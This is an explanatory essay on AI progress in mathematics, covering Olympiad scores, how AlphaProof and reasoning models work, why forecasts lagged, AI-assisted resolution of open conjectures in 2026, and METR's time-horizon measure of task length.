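In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points on that year's Olympiad problems, one below the threshold for gold. People had translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly the threshold, with systems that read the problems in English. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model without entering. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (TBPN Digest, 2025) reports that 569 of the 630 students also failed to solve the sixth. Twenty-six students scored higher than the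 two systems.

Christiano accepted that he had lost. His 4% forecast held up better, though it was close. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 contest, which only five students solved. But Christiano had set a rule in advance for choosing the hardest problem. Under that rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3.

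In July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored a perfect 42 at the Olympiad (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (*Наздогнав людей*, 2026). RedNote said that it received the problems only after the students had finished, that nobody could help the model, and that the Olympiad's organisers marked its answers. The best AI systems, which 26 students had outscored a year earlier, now tied with the top students.

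### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so a computer can check every step. Very few mathematical problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind had to produce more before it could train the system.

1. **Translation.** A language model turned about a million ordinary problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this mattered less than one might expect. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.
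2. **Search.** A neural network looks at what remains to be proved and suggests the next step. It also estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program uses both to decide which lines of attack to pursue, much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero chose moves in chess and Go.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, DeepMind uses it to train the network, which then suggests better steps on harder problems.
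4. **Further training on the problem at hand.** If a contest problem resists, the system generates a huge number of variants, such as special cases and simpler versions. It trains on these and returns to the original.

Suppose the system has to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. It could split the claim into two cases, *n* even and *n* odd, which leaves two smaller goals that must both be proved. It could instead rewrite the expression as *n*(*n* + 1) and use the fact that one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even. The network might estimate that the second route is shorter, and the search would then try it first.

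Training on variants took most of the three days. It also makes the system's ability hard to describe, because the network that solved problem 6 had been specialized for similar problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry, because Olympiad geometry suits a dedicated program. In 2022, a former contestant had pointed out in a reply to Christiano that software could probably already solve most such problems once someone had put them into algebraic form.

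### Reasoning models

The systems of 2025 were reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of working before they answer. They used neither Lean nor a separate geometry program. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which teaches them to try an approach, check it and start again if it fails. The models usually do better if they can write more before answering, so a developer can improve accuracy by using more computation. Google's Deep Think also pursues several lines of reasoning at once and combines them.

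OpenAI announced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It scored 94.8% on MATH, while GPT-4o, which the company had released four months earlier, scored 60.3%.

Olympiad problems were harder to train for because a proof has no final answer that a program can check against a known one. Google developed Deep Think using two sets of Olympiad-style problems, one with short answers and one requiring proofs. It beat the best model from any other company by 6.9 points on the answers and by 42.4 on the harder proofs, so a model could evidently find answers well but still struggle to justify them.

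In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked under contest rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools, and that the result did not come from a narrow, task-specific method. If so, the gold was stronger evidence about other kinds of reasoning than AlphaProof's silver. The drawback was that people had to judge the proofs. The Independent quotes Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, as saying that the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

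*MathArena* (2025) tested publicly available models on the same six problems, and none reached 40% of the points, whereas the two companies' unreleased systems had 83%. Publicly available models closed the gap within a year. The software company Cline tested models on the 2026 problems and reported the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 at a cost of $3.23, and a small DeepSeek model scored 30 for 12 cents. The median student scored 16.

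### Why the forecasts were too slow

Forecasters had very little data. In 2021 researchers had published MATH results for only a couple of models, and Christiano wrote that for the Olympiad there was practically no trend to extrapolate. The lack of data explains why a forecast might miss, but not why so many missed in the same direction with so much confidence. With so little data, a forecaster should give a wide range. Sudden jumps also had a precedent, since scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH by 2022 more than a 5% chance.

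More data does seem to help forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The reasoning model o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24% shortly before these forecasts, so the forecasters knew about the new method and roughly how much it could do.

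In hindsight, the largest single cause of the misses seems to be that earlier forecasters mostly did not allow for methods nobody had tried yet, since each big jump came with a change of method. The results available in 2021 came from models that answered without writing out their steps or voting, while Minerva did both. Christiano and Yudkowsky were both thinking mainly of programs that prove formal theorems. AI won silver in roughly that way, but gold came from reasoning models, whose training became widely known only in late 2024. A forecaster in 2021 could not have named this method but could have allowed for an unknown one, as Steinhardt partly did when he listed possible improvements for 2023.

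Forecasters' reluctance to give dramatic answers probably mattered too. Steinhardt admitted that the 2021 forecasts for MATH seemed too high to him, and they were far too low. In the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored or was about to score. Some may have missed the news of Minerva's result. But a probability of 2.3% is also an extreme answer, and a forecaster who was cautious about her own judgement would have given a number further from zero. These forecasters were not cautious about technology in general, either. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

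Some forecasts required more than an AI winning gold. The contest rules that Christiano and Yudkowsky started from required developers to publish the AI's code before the Olympiad began, and Metaculus had a similar condition. Neither gold-winning system of 2025 met it. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* used most of Metaculus's terms but dropped this one. A late Metaculus date may therefore partly reflect doubts that a company would publish the code for its best system. But the condition can't explain much of the general error, because Yudkowsky explicitly set it aside as a foolish obstacle and still committed only to "at least 16%".

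Luck played some part in the timing. In both 2024 and 2025, one point made the difference between gold and silver. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 exam had five problems of easy to medium difficulty and one very hard one. Only one other exam since 2000 had so many easier problems. Christiano had thought AI was twice as likely to win gold as to solve the hardest problem, because with four attempts it might get an easy year. A more typical exam in 2025 might have delayed gold to 2026. Christiano's forecast would then have held up, but the perfect scores of 2026 would still have come two years before the Metaculus median.

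### What a medal shows about professional mathematicians

A system that scores gold at the Olympiad can find and write out proofs at a level few people of any age reach. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, many professional mathematicians would need more than the allotted time to solve even one Olympiad problem. So the systems of 2025 were already better than the median professional at this task. But professionals don't train for it, and such problems are only a small part of their work.

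Olympiad problems have short solutions that use school mathematics, and contestants know that a solution exists, as in Steinhardt's combinatorics test. A researcher may need to invent a concept before she can state the problem properly. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician's article in Scientific American, gives this difference as one reason for doubting that the gold medals of 2025 meant AI would replace mathematicians.

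The contest can't show how far a system exceeds the best students either, because the maximum score is 42. Scores also depend on how people run and mark the test. The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the 2026 problems, while Cline gave it 35.

After Minerva's result in 2022, one assistant professor said that he couldn't win Olympiad gold himself, but that he would be extremely surprised if AI could take over his job before it won gold. AI did win gold first, and within about a year it was also solving open research problems.

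## Research mathematics: forecasts and the open problems solved in 2026

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* took notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians have about a 7% chance of settling any one famous conjecture in a given decade. In 2026, AI systems and mathematicians working with them settled dozens of famous conjectures in about six months.

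### What forecasters expected

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center forecast that AI vastly superhuman at mathematics could plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He thought this was a serious possibility even if AI did not speed up AI research, and that the same systems might still do worse than people at most office jobs. One description of such a system, from the discussion of his forecast, was that within a couple of hours it would prove or disprove any statement a human mathematician could have settled in ten years. About a year later, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace of progress.

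Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more doubtful. In an interview with Epoch AI before the main results of 2026, he compared the hardest open problems AI had solved to Olympiad problems of low or middling difficulty. When he asked models for ideas about a deep open problem, they almost always produced nonsense. Models were good at proving inequalities and at work where they could write code, such as searching for a counterexample. In algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a similar result in the literature and added a step or two. Litt thought the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months.

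He also thought AI's ability could stay uneven for a long time. Mathematicians are good at very different things, so he regarded a model as one more mathematician, excellent at some problems and poor at others. An AI that wrote outstanding papers would still leave plenty for people to do, just as a brilliant colleague does. But he expected automated systems to have advantages over humans in many areas of mathematics within 15 or 20 years.

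Litt has a bet on this with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at odds of 3 to 1. Besiroglu wins if, by early 2030, an AI can autonomously produce papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, would have accepted when they made the bet. The AI must be able to do this regularly, so one lucky counterexample to a famous conjecture isn't enough. Each paper must also cost no more than about $100,000, a rough estimate of what a human mathematician's paper costs. At these odds, Litt breaks even if Besiroglu has a 25% chance of winning. Litt said in the interview that 25% now felt a little low, and his interviewer recalled that Besiroglu had moved in the other direction.

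Other projections used FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems have known answers. One of Litt's interviewers extended the trend in scores and expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of the following year. Litt replied that this wouldn't mean models could explore new examples as a researcher does. Epoch AI has another benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that the mathematicians who contribute a problem rate how much a solution would matter and guess how long the best-placed person would need for a 50% chance of solving it.

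Epoch AI counts a problem on its *open problems* list as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. One solution failed this test because one of its authors had said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the model's. Around the start of August 2026, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

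Forecasters thought the most famous problems were much further away. Litt gave a 15% chance that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years by adapting a known proof of a related result. He predicted that in the same period AI would autonomously solve none of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

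### From Erdős problems to famous conjectures

The first open problems that AI solved were minor. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which a public website collects and labels as open or solved. In January 2026 AI solved number 728, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first that an AI had solved autonomously without anybody finding an earlier solution. Others turned out not to be open. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mentions that number 397 had been set in China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad.

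Google DeepMind tested this more systematically with Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof in English, checks it and revises it. The company ran it on 700 Erdős problems labelled open, used AI to screen out doubtful answers and had experts examine the rest. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the study addressed 13 problems, five with solutions that seemed to be new and eight with solutions the system found in the literature. Liu counts four new solutions. On either count, Aletheia found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the problems, and most of its successes came from searching the literature. It did better on a question about "eigenweights", numbers that earlier mathematicians had worked out only in simple cases. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia found a general formula for them without human help.

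The first result to impress mathematicians widely came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A 10-by-10 grid with spacing 1 has 100 points and 180 such pairs, and other arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that the number is at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model used number fields, a tool from a distant part of mathematics, to build arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however large *n* gets. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation. According to Liu, many mathematicians think the method is original enough for a journal like the *Annals*.

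In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse near each point. The conjecture was that the map then also has an inverse overall, so no two points are sent to the same place. Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample of degree 7 in three variables. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different points have the same image, and other researchers verified it in a proof assistant within a day. The counterexample leaves open the two-variable case, which experts care about most.

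On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by its unreleased model Astra, all with Lean proofs. One of them disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about infinite symmetry groups and the algebras built from them. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per result. This figure seems to exclude failed attempts and the work of the people who used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Some researchers in these fields suspected that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

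### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that an internal model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000, per full solution. Litt had thought that models would first need to work on something for as long as a person does. This was wrong for most of these problems, though at least one important result took more than the standard procedure.

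One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In another, the model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation like *y*² = *x*³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other papers in the release, so an error in either would undermine it too.

After errors turned up, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired fourteen within days, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for new mathematics. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI agent he helped build to check proofs, found mistakes in 11 of the preprints. But specialists were mostly struck by how much the model had solved. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu wrote that the list contained almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this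 to happen about a year later.

### Translating research proofs into Lean

Few people have time to check hundreds of long papers, so a translation into Lean is very valuable. Mathematicians call it autoformalization when AI does the translating. The system first writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean, then splits the proof into many small lemmas, with a placeholder for each proof. Agents replace the placeholders one at a time. When Lean rejects an attempt, it returns an error message, and the agent tries again. Many agents can work at once, because one can use a lemma that another hasn't proved yet.

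Until mid-2026 this worked badly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Meta released translations of 26 textbooks in May that were full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long that nobody had fully understood. The 96 errors it found in 47 published papers were all minor and correctable.

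Published figures for the share of papers in the October release with Lean code or proofs differ, perhaps because people count different things. Xena counted about 290 papers with Lean code, or 40% of the 722. Excluding the 38 or so papers whose code doesn't state the main theorem lowers the share to 35%, close to Quanta Magazine's "about a third". Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, which means more than half of the papers came without one.

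### The Riemann hypothesis: what Claude did and what people did

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below *x*, and the size of its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros except a well-understood set have real part exactly 1/2, which would keep the error to roughly √*x*. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8). There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶. The October result allows an error of roughly 10¹⁴ in estimating that number, more than a third of the total, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to roughly 10⁸.

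On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. **A ceiling.** The proof constructs weighted sums over primes and shows that, throughout certain long ranges of *x*, they never rise much above √*x*. Almost all the difficulty is here.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part 0.6 would make such a sum swing up to about *x*^0.6 somewhere in those ranges, which would break the ceiling. The same goes for any real part above 1/2.
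3. **Symmetry.** The zeros are arranged symmetrically around the line with real part 1/2. Since none lie to the right, none lie to the left.

Alpöge chose the problem and the approach. He started from a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a similar statement about curves. The method uses polynomials that have zeros of high multiplicity at certain points. For example, (*x* − 2)⁵ has a zero of multiplicity five at *x* = 2, because the factor *x* − 2 appears five times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such polynomials. Alpöge says he had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem.

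Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude then left him far behind. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the work took from 6 October to 16 November, and that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A written version ran past 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code.

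Alpöge guided Claude for months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta article summarized in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell either, because nobody has given the same model to other number theorists or run it on the problem without a number theorist's help.

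Other people checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions:

- The formal statement must be the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code must compile, and dozens of people compiled it.
- The code must prove that statement and not a subtly different one. Volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
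- The proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several independently written checkers accepted it.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) checked this version as well in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and all six checkers accepted it. Explaining the proof is going more slowly. Rubinstein's own guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) is much shorter but omits the derivation of an essential bound. In early December, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true, but no one could fully explain why.

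### How many famous problems have fallen

Lists of spectacular results can't show what share of the important problems AI has solved, because their writers pick the successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and then checking which have been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The earlier record fits well with a half-life of 100 years, which implies that mathematicians should resolve about 0.7 of 100 such problems a year.

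djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture can be quick to check, and a system might find it by searching, without developing a general argument. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release. If AI were succeeding mostly by search, its share should be clearly higher than the human one.

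Counting mentions favours problems with well-known names in large fields. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which matters more. Leech and colleagues report that the October release had apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. Language models may also favour famous problems, so the two rankings could share a bias. But the pace has risen nearly a hundredfold, so the rankings would have to be badly wrong to change the overall conclusion.

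### AI against the median, the best and the whole field

AI is clearly better than the median professional mathematician at solving problems that are already precisely stated. Litt says that mathematicians typically write one or two papers a year, and most of them never settle a famous conjecture. AI is also far cheaper, with an upper estimate of $17,000 per full solution, compared with the $100,000 that Litt and Besiroglu allowed for a single top paper.

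AI also outperforms the best individual mathematician in the number of famous problems solved. The whole profession resolved four of djbinder's top 100 in its best earlier year, so no individual can have resolved more than four in any earlier year. The model behind the October release also worked across most areas of mathematics, whereas even the best mathematicians specialize. However, it failed to fully solve about 94% of the problems it tried. A leading specialist might still do better on one of those given a few years, but nobody has tested this.

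It is harder to judge whether AI exceeds the whole field of human mathematicians. Progress on famous problems is far faster than anything the field managed before, but AI and mathematicians made it together. People chose the problems and, in cases like the Riemann hypothesis, steered the work. AI also relied on what people had already proved. DePue, in *Cited by AGI*, counted 9,399 human authors in the bibliographies of the October manuscripts. Human mathematicians rely on earlier work just as heavily, so this doesn't make the achievement smaller. But because people were so involved, the comparison is between the field with AI and the field without it, and nobody knows how AI would do alone over several years.

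Neither side seems to have announced a settlement of the Litt–Besiroglu wager, whose deadline is more than three years away. AI appears to have met the cost condition by a wide margin, and hundreds of results from one model are good evidence that it can do this regularly. Liu thinks that many of the October results, if correct, would be publishable in top journals. Litt's best remaining argument may be that papers in the *Annals* have to be readable, and some of the October manuscripts are not. Besiroglu is now the clear favourite. Litt has come to think that the wager is a poor measure of whether AI has overtaken mathematicians, because an AI can write *Annals* papers in some areas and be of little use in others.

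Litt's forecast about the Millennium problems was less accurate. He can still say that AI hasn't solved the Riemann hypothesis autonomously, since Alpöge guided it. But he had also said that the tasks AI could help with, or soon would be able to, weren't the main obstacles to resolving major conjectures, and that was wrong within a year. He was partly right about the method of proof. He expected it to adapt ideas from the known proof for curves, and Alpöge's argument does descend from a proof of that result, though not the one Litt had in mind.

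### Choosing problems, building theories and explaining results

Mathematicians also decide what is worth proving. Before the results of 2026, Litt listed abilities he hadn't yet seen in AI, including making an interesting definition, conjecturing a new phenomenon, building a theory and inventing a technique. He said a mathematician gets to know a new object by playing with examples for months. He thought a model could read a paper about the object but couldn't become familiar with it unless somebody trained a new model.

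AI has since invented techniques. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reaction to OpenAI's proof, which was that it uses a "completely new bizarre code" unlike those specialists had tried. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks in the solutions to two unrelated October problems, and called the solutions deeply creative.

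In all these cases, however, people had set the model's goal. There is much less evidence that AI can choose good goals, though Liu describes a case in which his team's agent Pharos created a framework to unify two problems. Jason Wei's verifier's law gives a reason to expect AI to be worse at choosing goals than at reaching them, because mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a definition was fruitful. But this gap may not last, since Litt had also thought that inventing techniques was out of reach.

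AI is worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. Moshkovitz complained that OpenAI's paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, even though known results seemed to rule that out. But when she asked Astra for a clear statement of one part, it assembled one from claims scattered through the paper. Sernau's shorter proof and Rubinstein's guide also relied on AI, so AI's explanations may improve quickly once companies work on them.

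How much this matters depends on what one thinks mathematics is for. Aaronson argues that one reason to keep human understanding central is that people who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some practical. He concedes that this argument fails for anyone happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. Persiflage tells students that understanding is the goal, and expects that those who want it will have much to look forward to.

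Other mathematicians think the companies are damaging the field. Henry Wilton, writing on Proofs and Prompts, thinks open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over generations to give their work direction, and that solving hundreds in a day destroys much of it. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests against an AI problem-solving event at Caltech, points out that mathematicians also teach, mentor and explain their methods. Its signatories say that when a company publishes a proof, other people have to check and explain it without pay or credit. Aaronson dismisses the view that companies should leave open problems alone. He thinks a published problem is there for anyone to solve.

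Critics like Wilton mostly don't deny that AI can solve the problems, but they disagree with its defenders about who should do the rest of the work and who gets the credit. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, stresses that somebody has to work out what the good conjectures are, but accepts that solving problems no longer sets mathematicians apart. Sauer warns that if mathematicians keep defining their profession by whatever AI can't do yet, they will have less and less to do.

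### Would AI now pass Steinhardt's combinatorics test?

Steinhardt gave a 50% chance that a model in 2030, given five random theorems from a combinatorics journal, would prove more of them, and faster, than the median member of a mathematics department. The closest thing to a trial came in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their current research. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and that most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

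If a model has a 50% chance of proving each of Steinhardt's five theorems, and its successes are independent, it has a 97% chance of proving at least one, an 81% chance of proving at least two and a 50% chance of proving at least three. These are its chances of proving more than the median faculty member if the median is zero, one or two, respectively. Most of the faculty work in other areas, so a median of zero or one seems likely unless they have weeks for each theorem. By this estimate, the models of February 2026 would probably have proved more theorems than the median member.

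Later models have solved, usually within hours, problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. A model from December 2026 would almost certainly pass, even on theorems it had not seen in training, about four years before Steinhardt's date.

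## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, so anyone can count how many AI has solved, but programmers have no such list. Forecasts of AI's ability to write software instead rely heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so it succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person four minutes. The best public models of November 2026 have horizons of up to 27 hours.

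METR's figure measures how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. The model might finish a task that takes people that long in a few minutes.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

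1. METR collects tasks in software engineering and AI research, such as writing a function or training an image classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers succeed, in 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
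3. A model gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
5. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes people *t* minutes, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is *h*₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*). At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so *h*₈₀ = 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*).

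Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Human time | Successes in 100 attempts | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89 | 8.1 | 2.09 |
| 2 hours | 67 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| 8 hours | 33 | 0.5 | −0.71 |

Task length doubles four times between 30 minutes and 8 hours, and the logarithm of the odds falls by 2.80, so *β* is 0.70. The odds roughly halve with each doubling. At 2 hours, the logarithm of the odds is 0.71 and log₂ 120 is 6.91, so *α* is 0.71 + 0.70 × 6.91, or 5.55. The formulas then give a 50% horizon of about four hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour.

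Other curves would also fit the data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming problems, and compared METR's logistic curve with one on which success decays exponentially with human time. If the 50% horizon is four hours, the exponential curve puts the 80% horizon at 77 minutes, compared with 60 on the logistic curve. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary for one benchmark and one human baseline, not as a theory of why models fail.

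METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth isn't built into the estimates.

### The trend since 2019

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

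Part of that change came from the new tasks rather than the models. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
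| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By February 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When a model fails so few tasks, METR can hardly tell a time horizon of 12 hours from one of 40. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that METR's chart, the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete. METR last added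 a model to it in May.

Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. She got this by extending the old trend and adding a little for a possible acceleration. Seven weeks later she thought her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure a horizon of that length.

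METR did build harder tasks, with answers a program can check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), which is between the two recent figures from version 1.1. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold if they double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, had already estimated growth of tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets, but the November figures show no sign of one.

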